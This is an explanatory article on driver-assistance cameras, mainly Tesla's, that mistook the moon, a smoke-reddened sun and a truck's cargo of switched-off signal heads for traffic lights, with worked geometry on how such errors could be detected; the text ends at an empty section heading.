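# False traffic lights: when driver-assistance cameras mistake the moon, business signs and truck cargo for signals

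## How a camera-based car detects and reacts to a traffic light

In July 2021, Tesla driver Jordan Nelson posted a video of his car's screen and windscreen, filmed while driving at night under a yellow moon. *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (Udayavani, 2021) describes how a yellow traffic light appeared on the screen, came closer and passed, followed by another. The road had no traffic lights, and Nelson wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down".

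Tesla's driver-assistance software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It finds traffic lights with cameras, and sometimes it reports one where none controls the road. Engineers call this a false detection, or false positive. A missed detection, or false negative, occurs when the software fails to report a real light or its colour. Since 2020 owners, nearly all of them Tesla drivers, have filmed false detections caused by the moon, a smoke-reddened sun, lettering on petrol-station flags and a truck loaded with switched-off signal heads (the housings that hold a traffic light's lamps). These objects do not all cause the error at the same stage of processing.

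### From image to braking

*Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) splits recognition into detection, which locates the lights in the image, and classification, which identifies each light's colour and any arrow. The car must also estimate how far away the light is and determine whether it applies to the car's own lane. All of these results must stay steady from one image to the next.

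**Finding a candidate.** A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws boxes around parts of the image and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Traffic lights are hard to detect because they are small and their backgrounds vary so much. One system in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues was meant to detect lights only 3 by 10 pixels. At that size, a light and its housing are little more than a dark smudge with a bright spot, and many other things look like that. Errors involving the moon, the sun and the flags must start at this stage, since none of them is a traffic light. The truck was carrying real signal heads, so a detector that marks them is right about the object, and the error has to come later.

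Some systems use a simple rule to classify a traffic light's colour. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, labels lights by hue, saturation and brightness, and its rule agreed with human annotators on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. Yellow caused most of the errors. Its hue range overlaps with red, and its minimum saturation is half that for red, so a pale yellow moon would probably count as yellow. The rule isn't designed to exclude the moon, because it runs only on objects that somebody has already marked as traffic lights.

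**Estimating the distance.** This is harder than it sounds. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, the traffic-light system of the University of Toronto's self-driving car, note that depth estimates from a single camera are poor in the sky region, that stereo cameras are unreliable at long range, and that laser scanners often do not reach high enough to hit a light. Where they can, they take the position from a stored map. For a light missing from the map they use the standard physical size of traffic lights:

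distance = focal length × real height ÷ height in the image

If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the housing is one metre tall (both figures are invented), a box 20 pixels high puts the light 100 metres away, and a box 40 pixels high puts it 50 metres away. The formula uses the height of a traffic light whatever the object is, so a 20-pixel patch of moon or lettering also gives 100 metres. The estimate is a useful check only if the software compares it with something else, such as how far the car has driven since the last image.

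Wu and colleagues start tracking an unmapped light once it has appeared in two consecutive images, and stop reporting it when it has been absent for more than 15. The first rule removes random errors very effectively. If a camera takes 36 images a second and the detector mistakes a roadside lamp for a traffic light in one image out of a hundred, a lamp in view for ten seconds will produce three or four false detections per pass. If the errors are independent, two in a row will happen only about once in 28 passes.

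This reasoning depends on false detections being independent from one image to the next. Wu and colleagues say they assume false detections are scattered and unlikely to recur in the same place. But the moon appears in nearly the same place for as long as the road runs straight, and whatever made it look like a light in one image is still there in the next.

Other smoothing rules lean towards reporting a light. Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, built an add-on for driving agents based on language models and tested it in a simulator. It looks at the last three images and gives each possible state a score

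W(c) = Σ (3 − k) · S(c), summed over the images k = 0, 1, 2 in which state c appeared,

where k = 0 is the current image and S is 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 for no detection. The highest score wins. This is sensible if the worry is a real red light that flickers out for a moment. But "no detection" always scores zero, so a single false red beats two empty images, and it goes on winning until it drops out of the three-image window.

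**Deciding whether the light governs the lane.** *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) matches traffic lights to the arrows painted on the road. On a public German dataset, its classifier was 96% accurate at judging whether an arrow applied to the car's lane. Schmidt and colleagues take the majority colour among the visible lights, or the most cautious colour if there is no majority. Both methods help at junctions with several lights, but neither helps much with a lone false light on an open road. Schmidt and colleagues' method would accept that light's colour as the majority, and *TLD-READY* treats every light as relevant when all of them show the same state. This step should also rule out the truck's signal heads, because lights that move with the traffic don't control any lane.

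The software then picks an action. In the system of Schmidt and colleagues, it sends the driving agent a line of text, such as "Yellow light, prepare to stop!" In a production car, it changes the car's speed and usually also adds an icon to the visualisation, the on-screen drawing of the car's surroundings.

How closely Tesla follows this sequence is not public. *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?*, an InsideEVs article, quotes Tesla's description of networks that detect objects and estimate depth from each camera separately. In an August 2021 talk, which pharath transcribed in *Tesla AI day 2021*, Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's vision team, described one large shared network with separate outputs for traffic lights, lane lines, cars and other things.

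Karpathy said that parts of the network take in most of the image, which helps it interpret unclear objects. For example, an unclear patch at the vanishing point of a highway is probably a car. The software therefore had context available, at least in principle. It is uncertain how well the traffic-light output used that context, so a common explanation of the false lights, that the software judges an object by its appearance alone (context-free detection), remains a hypothesis. Newer versions are even harder to analyze. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, described a single "end-to-end" network in place of separate modules for perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

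### The confidence threshold

A detector produces far more boxes than there are traffic lights, most of them with low scores. The engineers choose a threshold and discard everything below it. Take an invented drive past 100 real traffic lights and a few dozen objects that resemble them:

| Threshold | Real lights kept | Real lights missed | False lights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85 | 15 | 1 |
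| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 1 | 20 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds ten more real lights and adds five false ones, which looks like a good trade. Lowering it again to 0.3 finds four more real lights but adds fourteen false ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a real light is at least three and a half times as bad as reporting a false one. It may well be, because a missed red light can put a car into cross traffic, while a false light usually just slows the car, though braking for nothing can be dangerous when another car is close behind. Changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better detector or other evidence, such as a map of where traffic lights stand.

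The effect of a lower threshold also depends on the road. A long stretch of motorway has no real lights to find, so lowering the threshold only adds false ones. Polley and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their detector in a car in Karlsruhe. It nearly always got the colours right but produced many false detections, particularly where no traffic light was in view. They then labelled 9,600 images from their own drives and trained the model further on 9,000 of them. On the other 600, from a separate drive in a different season, its mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and false detections) rose from 0.28 to 0.959. Some of that gain came from arrow types missing from the original training data, so it doesn't show how many of the false lights went away. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026)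 still lists suppressing false positives among the field's open problems.

### Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control

Tesla's cars displayed traffic lights before they reacted to them. In December 2019 an update added traffic lights and stop signs to the on-screen visualisation. According to the release note, quoted by Ratchet+Wrench (2019), the new images "will not stop the car". The cars began reacting to them in spring 2020. That March, Electrek published the leaked manual in *Tesla self-driving traffic light and stop-sign interaction explained in leaked manual* (2020), when Tesla still called the feature "Stopping at Traffic Lights and Stop Signs". By mid-April a few cars in Tesla's early-access programme had it under its present name, according to Teslascope's *Release Notes* (2020). A wide release in the United States followed.

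The feature works on top of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, or Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to Tesla's current owner's manual, *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, the feature uses the forward-facing cameras "in addition to GPS data". It relies mainly on the cameras. Tesla tells owners to download the latest maps for better accuracy but warns that even the newest map lacks some traffic lights. Maps are therefore of limited use for ruling out false lights, because if the software ignored every light that was not on the map, the car would drive through real ones that the map had missed.

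The car slows for every traffic light it detects, including green lights, blinking yellow lights and lights that are switched off. It notifies the driver of the slowdown and shows a red line on the screen where it will stop. If the driver briefly presses the accelerator, the line turns grey and the car returns to its set speed. Otherwise, the car stops at the line.

Under the rules in Tesla's manual, a false detection can slow the car even if the system sees the light as green or unlit, and the driver has to notice the mistake and override the car. These errors would be harmless in a system that braked only for red and yellow lights.

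Tesla intended this caution. In the launch note, which InsideEVs reproduced, Tesla said the feature would be "conservative", slowing down often at first and behaving more naturally as Tesla learned from its fleet. The leaked manual and the current one both mention forward cameras and GPS, make the driver responsible, and list railway crossings, toll booths and temporary traffic lights as places where the feature may not work properly. Tesla still labels the feature a beta.

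At launch, a driver had to confirm at every green light. The main change came in June 2020, when a revised manual allowed the car to continue through a green light without confirmation if it was behind another car that was not stopping, as CleanTechnica reported in *Tesla Traffic Light & Stop Sign Control Manual Updated* (2020). The current manual keeps this exception, provided that the car detects the driver's hands on the wheel, and extends it to lights that are switched off. The exception does not cover yellow lights, so a car that has mistaken the moon for one should slow down even in moving traffic. Among the smaller changes, drivers can no longer confirm with the gear lever and must use the accelerator.

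In the current manual, Tesla also warns that the feature "may inaccurately detect a traffic light or stop sign" and slow the car unexpectedly, but gives no examples of what might cause a false detection.

### Product names, and what the screen proves

Press reports of the moon video disagree about which product was in use. Jalopnik's headline was *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021), while Futurism's was *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Tesla's names for two driver-assistance packages, and Tesla is partly responsible for the confusion between them. Its support page *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* lists traffic-light control under the Full Self-Driving package, but the feature runs with cruise control and Autosteer, which belong to Autopilot. Teslarati reported that at the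 wide release in 2020, an owner needed both the Full Self-Driving purchase and Tesla's newer "Hardware 3" computer to use what the same article called traffic-light control "for Autopilot".

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the current system that drives a whole route under the driver's supervision, stops at traffic lights "as necessary" and is not described as slowing for every green one. Readers therefore can't tell from a headline that mentions "Full Self-Driving" which software was running, or which rules the car was following when it encountered the false light.

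A traffic light on the car's screen does not always mean that the car will react to it. According to the manual for Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, the car responds only to lights that the display shows in bold, and it will not slow or stop at a junction without a red stop line on the display. Lights in an adjacent lane, or well off to the side, appear faded, and the car does not slow for them. In an owner's video, then, a traffic light on the screen is evidence of a detection, while a red stop line, a message about slowing or a falling speed is evidence of a reaction. The manual describes how the feature should behave, though, and a fault could make it behave differently.

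The car may also have detected a light that its screen did not show. Karpathy said in 2021 that the display renders only parts of the car's internal model of the road. Tesla cautions in the manual for its newer system, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, that the visualisation "may not be a holistic representation" of what the software takes into account.

The moon video clearly shows the false lights, but the evidence that the car slowed is mostly Nelson's own account. Viewers pointed out to him that the speed on the screen did not seem to change. He answered that the slowdown was not firm but that he could feel it in the car, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*.

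## The moon and the setting sun taken for traffic lights

Nelson's clip lasts 23 seconds in NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Features Mistakes Moon For Traffic Light* (2021), and Udayavani counted thirteen yellow lights on the screen. According to Futurism, the display showed a steady 64 mph, a speed at which a car covers about 660 metres in 23 seconds. If NDTV showed the whole video, the software displayed a new traffic light every 1.8 seconds on average, or about every 50 metres.

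SlashGear noted headlights in the background and a sky that looked like twilight, and Udayavani's reporter saw a car ahead on the screen. Jalopnik called the moon low, while Udayavani called it high. Jalopnik is almost certainly right. Nelson posted the clip on Thursday, 22 July 2021, according to Levin's Business Insider article *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, and the moon was full the following evening. A nearly full moon is almost opposite the sun, so it is near the horizon at twilight.

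It is harder to establish how much the car slowed. Nelson said he could feel a slowdown, which SlashGear described as a slight hesitation each time a light appeared on the screen. Input's *Tesla's Autopilot thinks the moon is a big old traffic light* described the car as "slowing down gently each time", and *Tesla Autopilot Is Mistaking The Moon For Amber Traffic Lights* (Dunhill, 2021) reported that the system repeatedly tried to slow the car. Both articles rely on Nelson's post and video, so they don't add independent evidence. *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, is more cautious and says the error "allegedly" kept slowing the car.

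The driver could have felt the car hesitate while the display stayed at 64 mph, because the display rounds to whole miles per hour. A car of roughly the Model 3's size and shape that stops driving its wheels at that speed loses speed to air and tyre drag at something like 0.25 m/s² (a rough estimate from typical figures), so a one-second pause in power would slow it by about half a mile per hour. But someone watching the screen and expecting a slowdown might also feel one that didn't happen. Press descriptions of the clip mention the yellow lights but no red stop line, and Tesla's manual ties slowing at a junction to that line, so if the car did ease off, it probably never started planning a stop. SlashGear couldn't tell whether Nelson was pressing the accelerator.

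Levin also mentions a second owner, who posted a video of the same thing happening, but the article doesn't give the place, date or speed. This second case makes it less likely that the cause was a fault specific to Nelson's car, such as a dirty or badly aimed camera.

### Did smoke colour the moon?

Dunhill thought wildfire smoke was the most probable reason for the yellow colour, and the timing fits. *Descriptive Text Narrative for Smoke/Dust Observed in Satellite Imagery* (2021), from the US weather and oceans agency NOAA, covers the period up to 9:05 p.m. Eastern time on 22 July. It describes smoke over most of the United States from fires in the American West and Canada, with thicker smoke over the north central states and in a band stretching to the Mid-Atlantic coast. The exceptions were parts of western California, Oregon and Washington, and relatively clear areas from the Southwest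 across the central Rockies and over parts of the Southeast.

The next evening, a Reuters crew filmed the full moon briefly turning orange as it rose over Washington, D.C. Reuters' *Wildfires turn the moon orange* (2021) attributes the tint to the same fires. People as far away as New York noticed red suns and moons that week, according to Space.com's *Wildfires are turning the sun and moon red*.

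Smoke is a likely but unproven explanation, because none of the press reports gives Nelson's location. Even if he was driving under the smoke, the satellite analysis wouldn't prove that it was the cause, because NOAA made no quantitative estimate of the smoke's density or height.

The moon can look yellow without smoke. When it is low, its light crosses much more air on the way to the camera, and the air scatters away more of the blue. If an ordinary low moon is enough to cause the error, the conditions return every month. This is roughly Levin's complaint, that the moon is a constant and a self-driving system ought to cope with it. If the error also needs smoke, it should be rare. Tesla's cars had been reacting to traffic lights for about fifteen full moons by July 2021, and the video that drew wide notice came from a week of heavy smoke. This is only weak evidence that the error needs smoke,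 because many owners may have seen a false light under an ordinary moon and not filmed it.

### The red sun

In 2020 a Tesla owner described an earlier case in a Tesla Motors Club forum thread, *AP sees the sun as a Red traffic light at dusk* ("AP" is Autopilot). The owner was driving on a freeway at 65 mph. The sun was straight ahead of the lane, at about the height of a traffic light, and smoke from fires in Southern California had turned it into a small red disc. The screen showed a red light several times, and the car slowed down.

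When asked for more detail, the owner wrote that the car slowed gradually and that it felt the same as approaching a junction with a red light. That is a stronger reaction than the one Nelson described, but there is less documentation. The owner gave a written account and one photograph, with no film of the screen and no figure for how much speed the car lost. Another owner in the thread, from Silicon Valley, had seen orange and reddish light for four or five days, which supports the report of smoke but not the report of braking. Much of the rest of the thread is an argument over whether bug reports made by voice command are ever sent from the car.

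The smoke dimmed the sun as well as reddening it. The sun is normally far too bright for a car's camera to record as a coloured disc, and its glare is more likely to hide a real signal than to create a false one. Behind enough smoke, it looks like a dim red circle with a sharp edge.

Sunlight or other outside light entering the lens of a traffic signal can make an unlit lamp look lit, even to a person. Signal engineers have long dealt with this effect, called "sun phantom". Caltrans' *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), a chapter of California's edition of the national signal manual, recommends visors over the lamps partly to reduce it. Sun phantom doesn't explain the false lights on the freeway, because there were no signals there.

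An owner in Seattle replied in the same thread about waiting at traffic lights the evening before, facing the sun. The screen showed the sun as a third light among the real ones that kept switching between yellow and red. The owner guessed that the sun's orange fell between the two colours. The false light disappeared once the car started moving.

American traffic lights normally go from green to yellow to red and back to green, so a light that goes from red to yellow and back to red is either broken or not a traffic light. Software that stored the last few colours could reject such a light from the sequence alone.

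### How big the moon looks

The moon and the sun each fill about half a degree of the view, 0.52 degrees for the moon on average and 0.53 for the sun. The lamps of a traffic light come in fixed sizes. *Traffic Control Signal Indications*, a chapter of the US signal manual, allows three diameters: 4 inches, for bicycle signals only, 8 inches and 12 inches. Twelve inches is the standard for vehicles, with some exceptions. For small angles, the distance at which a lamp fills a given angle is

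distance = diameter ÷ angle in radians = 0.305 m ÷ 0.0091 ≈ 34 m, or 110 feet.

An 8-inch lamp looks as large as the moon at about 22 metres.

The owner on the freeway had judged the sun to be about the size of a traffic light "at about 100 ft from an intersection". A 12-inch lamp 100 feet away spans 0.57 degrees, which is within 10 percent of the sun's apparent size. If the owner meant 100 feet from the stop line, the lamp would be at least 140 feet away, because signals stand at least 40 feet beyond the line. At 140 feet it spans 0.41 degrees, which is still close.

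A detector can't tell the moon from a real lamp by size in a single image. Every real lamp that a car approaches appears the same size as the moon at some point, so a detector that rejected round lights half a degree across would miss real signals at 34 metres.

Height doesn't distinguish a low moon from a signal either. The Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2009), the edition in force when both owners were driving, limits the top of a signal housing to 21 feet above the road if the signal is 40 feet beyond the stop line, and to 24.9 feet if it is 51 feet beyond. If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road (an assumed figure) and the signal is 34 metres away, the top of the housing is at most 8 to 10 degrees above the camera's horizontal. Software could reject a moon 30 degrees up, because a lamp at that angle and distance would be about 21 metres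 above the road, but a moon 8 degrees up is at an angle where a legal signal could be.

The moon looks yellow and appears at the height of traffic lights only when it is low in the sky. This may be part of the reason owners don't report false lights every clear night.

The estimate so far assumes that the software takes the moon for a single lamp. If it takes the moon for an entire signal head, the invented 2,000-pixel camera and one-metre housing of the earlier example put the signal at about 110 metres, because the moon is about 18 pixels tall. Tesla's software could arrive at either distance or neither, since nobody outside the company knows what its network marks when it sees the moon. A camera that exposes for a dark road will also tend to smear a bright disc, making it look bigger and therefore nearer.

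### A real light grows

The moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and 10 metres of road makes no difference to how it looks. For a lamp 34 metres away, the same 10 metres is nearly a third of the distance. Suppose a car at 65 mph, about 29 m/s, approaches a lamp that hangs five metres above its camera, while the moon happens to start at the same height in the view:

| Time | Distance to lamp | Lamp's size | Lamp's height in view | Moon's size | Moon's height in view |
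|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 34 m | 0.51° | 8° | 0.52° | 8° |
| 0.34 s | 24 m | 0.71° | 12° | 0.52° | 8° |
| 0.69 s | 14 m | 1.17° | 20° | 0.52° | 8° |

After a third of a second, the real lamp looks 1.4 times larger and has climbed by half its original height in the view. After 1.2 seconds, the car has passed it. The moon's size and position in the view have not changed. With the same invented camera, the lamp grows from 18 pixels to 25 in those first 10 metres, much more than a detector's boxes normally jitter. A camera taking 36 images a second would have a dozen images in which to detect that growth.

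Growth in the image is harder to detect at long range, where it matters more. To stop from 65 mph at a comfortable 3 m/s², a car has to start braking about 140 metres before the stop line. At that distance a one-metre housing is about 14 pixels tall in this camera, and 20 metres closer it is between 16 and 17. Two pixels of growth is detectable but easier to lose in the noise. Travelling those 20 metres before braking takes 0.7 seconds, and the car then has to brake at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3. That is a small increase, but the delay would matter more on a wet road or if the light came into view late.

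One reply in the sun thread expected Tesla's coming rewrite of Autopilot to solve the problem because the new software would work in "4D", meaning three dimensions plus time. The growth test is about the simplest way to use time. Nelson's car repeatedly reported the moon as a traffic light the following summer, but it is unknown whether the car was running the rewritten software, so the episode doesn't show that the rewrite failed.

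The test doesn't work when the car is stopped, because a real lamp then neither grows nor climbs, and the sun looks just as fixed. In Seattle, the sun would also have been the right size for a signal lamp. Under Delaware's *2 Del. Admin. Code § 4D.14*, which follows the national manual, the nearest signal should stand between 40 and 180 feet beyond the stop line. At those distances, a 12-inch lamp looks about 1.4 to 0.3 degrees wide to a waiting driver, and the sun falls inside that range.

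The freeway case suggests that the Seattle car did not stop identifying the sun as a traffic light simply because the sun failed the growth test once the car moved. The freeway car was moving at 65 mph and the sun was failing the same test continuously, but the red light still appeared several times.

The Seattle owner offered another explanation, that the software counted the sun as a light because there were real lights on either side of it. In that case the surroundings would have caused the error, the reverse of context-free detection. The explanation is plausible. The California edition of the national manual requires at least two signal faces for through traffic, with their centres at least 8 feet apart, and Caltrans reports that a separate face over each through lane helps to reduce red-light violations. Three lights in a row are common over a wide road, and a red disc between two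 real signals is where a third would be.

Neighbouring lights can't be necessary for the error, since neither the freeway owner nor Nelson had a real signal in view, but they may make it easier. The Seattle car may also have rolled forward until a pole, a tree or one of the signals covered the sun. One forum post isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### Why the lights kept coming

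Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Elon Musk*) that the car's screen is a "health check" on the vehicle's perception. If he is right, the procession in Nelson's video is a fair picture of what the software had placed on the road. The explanation below of how it got there is inference, because Tesla hasn't published the relevant code.

The software could calculate a light's distance afresh from every image. The moon always looks the same size, so the answer would always be the same, and the screen would show one yellow light at a fixed distance ahead of the car. Alternatively, the software could estimate the distance when it first finds the light, fix the light at that point on the road, and then rely on the car's own movement. The light on the screen would approach at the speed of the car and go past. The moon would still be in the image,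 so the software would find a "new" light at the original distance, and the cycle would repeat.

Nelson's video seems to fit the second account. The screen may have shown a line of lights for a single moon because the system took the moon for a traffic light and assumed that it didn't move. This assumption is useful for real signals, whose measured distance jumps from image to image.

The spacing of the lights allows a rough check on the explanation. If each light appeared 34 metres ahead and lasted until the car reached it, the clip should contain about nineteen. If each appeared 110 metres ahead, it should contain six. Udayavani counted thirteen, which implies a starting distance of about 50 metres. That matches neither estimate, so it doesn't confirm how the software judged the distance. The 50-metre figure is also uncertain, because the first light may not have appeared at the very start,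 a light may have vanished before the car reached it, and NDTV's 23 seconds may not be the full recording.

Other mechanisms could produce a similar result. A network that estimates depth directly might output a distance that shrinks for a while and then jumps back. The tracker might lose the moon whenever the predicted position drifted too far from its position in the image, then start again. In each case, part of the software predicts that the light will get closer while the image shows that it doesn't. Comparing the expected size with the observed size would have revealed the error during the first 1.8 seconds, and twelve more times after that.

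### Braking for a light 34 metres away

Suppose the yellow light had been real. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² ÷ 2d.

Stopping from 65 mph within 34 metres takes a deceleration of about 12 m/s², and a good car on dry asphalt can manage only 9 or 10. Even if it braked as hard as it could from the start, it would cross the stop line at considerable speed. The sensible response to a yellow light that close is to keep going, because braking would leave the car moving slowly in the middle of the junction, where it could be hit from behind. Stopping from Nelson's 64 mph within 50 metres takes about 8 m/s², which is possible but is an emergency stop, and no driver should make one for a yellow light.

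For a red light, however, braking at 8 m/s² over 34 metres would slow a car from 65 mph to about 39 mph. The car would still run the light, but a collision with a crossing car would be far less severe.

Neither car reacted that sharply. The freeway owner described the gentle slowing of a normal approach to a junction, which doesn't fit a stop planned for 34 metres ahead. The software may have placed the sun much farther away, at around 100 metres or more, or it may limit how hard it brakes for any traffic light, whatever the distance. In Nelson's car, each light may have disappeared before the car could slow much. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² for one second loses less than 5 mph, and one that applies the brakes progressively would lose even less.

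Levin points out that even gentle slowing on a motorway can be dangerous. Futurism saw no danger to anyone in the video but warned against treating such glitches as merely funny. Neither the press descriptions of the video nor the forum thread gives the distance to the car behind.

### Other clues that these were not traffic lights

The growth test uses only the camera and the speedometer. The road rules supply several more clues, some of them cheap to check.

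Real signals on a fast road are normally visible from well beyond 50 metres. Caltrans' chapter calls for two signal faces to be continuously visible from a minimum distance before the stop line, and for a warning sign where the road makes that impossible. A light that first appears at 50 metres on a straight road is therefore suspect, but this can't be a hard rule because a lorry can hide a real signal until late.

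Signals also don't stand 50 metres apart on a highway. The same chapter advises against putting signals on pedestrian crossings within 300 feet (about 90 metres) of another traffic signal, unless an engineering study supports it. Thirteen signals about 165 feet apart would go against the spirit of that advice. Software that kept a list of recent signals could have detected this unlikely spacing by the second or third light.

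A yellow light in the United States normally lasts between three and six seconds, but the moon in Nelson's video stayed yellow for 23. Checking how long each light lasted would have missed the error, because the software kept starting a new light and none of the thirteen lasted long enough to look wrong. The check would have to time the spot in the image instead of each light the software placed on the road.

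A signal's backplate, the dull black panel around its lamps, helps distinguish it from the sun but is less useful with the moon. Caltrans recommends backplates on roads of 45 mph and above because they make the signal stand out. By day, bright sky surrounds the sun instead of a black panel. At night, a real signal may look like nothing more than a glowing disc in the dark, as the moon does. The manual permits a yellow reflective strip that shows the backplate's rectangular outline at night but doesn't require one, so software can't rely on it.

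The type of road might have been the easiest clue for the freeway car. Freeways have no ordinary junctions, and although a stored map may lack individual traffic lights, it seldom mislabels a freeway. Some freeways do have signals on entry ramps or temporary lights at roadworks, so software would do better to require stronger evidence there than to ignore all lights.

Some people replying to Nelson proposed giving Tesla's neural networks the moon's future path across the sky. Input's writer made fun of them, but the idea would work better as a patch than it sounds. The clock and GPS position give the direction of the moon and the sun to within a fraction of a degree, the car's heading is available while it moves, and software could treat any yellow or red disc at that spot with suspicion. It couldn't simply ignore the disc, because a real signal occasionally hangs directly in front of the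 moon, so the car would have to check whether the light grew. For a moving car, that growth test is enough by itself. The predicted positions would be useful at a stop line like the one in Seattle, where nothing in view is growing.

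## The truck carrying switched-off traffic lights

Seven weeks before Nelson filmed the moon, another Tesla owner posted a video on Reddit of a Model 3's screen as the car travelled on Autopilot at about 80 mph behind a truck. The software drew the truck as a plain box. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun Video Game* describes a constant stream of traffic lights flying out of the back of the drawn truck and over the Tesla. The owner later posted a second clip, filmed from the car, which showed that the truck was carrying traffic lights. Jalopnik counted three, and Futurism reported that they were switched off.

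Futurism also noted that the car never seemed to brake hard, as it might have for a red light. It may have slowed a little, but neither article mentions this. AI Incident Database's *Incident 533* dates the case to 2 June 2021 and names the software as Full Self-Driving, while both articles name Autopilot. The entry also says the driver posted on Twitter, but the tweet it reproduces calls the poster "the author", so the Twitter account had probably copied the clips from Reddit.

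The trigger is much more certain than in the moon case because the second clip shows what was in front of the camera. The location and the distance to the truck are unknown.

### A real traffic light that governs no road

Unlike the moon and the sun, the truck's cargo was a set of real traffic lights. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a short blog post, remarks that one might argue that "the computer is doing it right". The case still counts as a false detection because the software treated the lights as signals on the highway, where no traffic light governed the road.

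Traffic law makes the same distinction. In California, it is an offence to disobey a device "erected or maintained by lawful authority", according to the law firm Shouse Law's explanation of section 21461 of the state's Vehicle Code. Traffic lights carried as cargo are neither erected nor maintained as signals. A signal head's legal status depends on who put it up and where, which a close-up picture of its housing doesn't show.

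A highway location doesn't rule out a real signal either, because entry ramps can have them. Under California's rule for these signals, reproduced in Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 21455*, drivers must stop at the signal itself if no sign, crosswalk or line marks where to stop.

### Why the lights streamed

Tesla has not explained the stream, so this explanation is an inference. If the software fixes a light to the spot on the road where it first detects it, as the moon video suggested, it would have placed a signal at the truck's current position. The Tesla would pass that spot a moment later, but the real signal head would still be in view on the truck, so the software would detect it again as a new light.

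This would explain why the lights seemed to come out of the truck. It also implies that the software's distance estimate was roughly right when each light appeared, whereas any distance it estimated for the moon would have been meaningless.

At 80 mph a car covers 35.8 metres a second. If the truck was 50 metres ahead (an invented figure, like the others in this example), each light would last 1.4 seconds before the car reached it, so three signal heads would produce about two new lights a second. At 30 metres, they would produce between three and four. Nelson's screen showed one about every 1.8 seconds with the moon, so the truck should have produced a much denser stream. Futurism's comparison with a "bullet hell" video game suggests that it did. A proper check would need the number of lights and the length of the clip, which neither article gives.

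A neural network trained only on stationary traffic lights could also produce the same picture, because it may learn to predict that any light will come closer, even if no programmer wrote that assumption into the code. Fixing this would take new training examples or a separate check on the network's output, whereas engineers can change a written rule directly.

### Checking the lights against the truck

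The growth test rules out the truck's lights as well as the moon, because neither gets bigger in the camera image as the car drives on. A light that doesn't grow could be very far away or moving with the traffic, and seeing the truck shows which. The table uses the 2,000-pixel camera and one-metre signal housing from the earlier examples, with both vehicles travelling at 80 mph and the truck 50 metres ahead.

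| Time | Distance to a fixed light | Its height in the image | Distance to a light on the truck | Its height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 40 pixels | 50 m | 40 pixels |
| 0.2 s | 43 m | 47 pixels | 50 m | 40 pixels |
| 0.5 s | 32 m | 62 pixels | 50 m | 40 pixels |
| 1 s | 14 m | 140 pixels | 50 m | 40 pixels |

The software can turn this into a speed:

speed of the light over the ground = speed of the car − rate at which the distance shrinks

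A car travelling at 35.8 m/s (80 mph) approaches a real signal at that speed because the signal is stationary. The car's distance to the lights on the truck stays the same, so they must also be moving at 80 mph. Cruise control already has to estimate the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. A light with the same distance and speed as the truck is almost certainly on the truck.

The measurement doesn't have to be very accurate. An error of one pixel in a 40-pixel box changes the distance by about 1.25 metres, so the difference between two readings could be off by 2.5 metres. The car would get 7 metres closer to a fixed light in the first fifth of a second, nearly three times as much. A camera taking 36 images a second would record seven images in that time.

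The distance estimate would be worse if the signal heads were lying on their sides. A standard three-lamp head is about a metre long but only about 35 centimetres wide, so on its side it would be 14 pixels tall in this camera. Software that expected a height of one metre would place it about 143 metres away. A fixed light at that distance would grow from 14 pixels to about 19 in a second, so the test would be slower but still usable.

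Height also helps distinguish a working signal from cargo. The federal signal manual requires the bottom of a signal hanging over a lane to be at least 15 feet above the road, so that trucks can pass underneath. For a camera 1.4 metres off the ground, the bottom of a signal at that height and 50 metres away would appear about 128 pixels above the horizon, while the top of cargo 2.5 metres above the road would appear only 44 pixels above it. Hills make this check less reliable, because a two-degree error in the estimated slope of the road shifts these positions by about 70 pixels. Comparing speeds is much less sensitive to slope.

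Motion doesn't always distinguish cargo from working signals. When the Tesla and the truck both stop at a junction, the lights on the truck are as still as the real signals above them, so the software would need a record that the truck's lights were moving a few seconds earlier. It would have no such record if the truck was already parked when the Tesla arrived. Some roadworks signals also stand on trailers, so drivers may have to obey the same signal that workers towed as cargo earlier that day.

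The software also cannot ignore every lamp on a vehicle, because drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo that passed such buses, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

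### Why the car didn't brake hard

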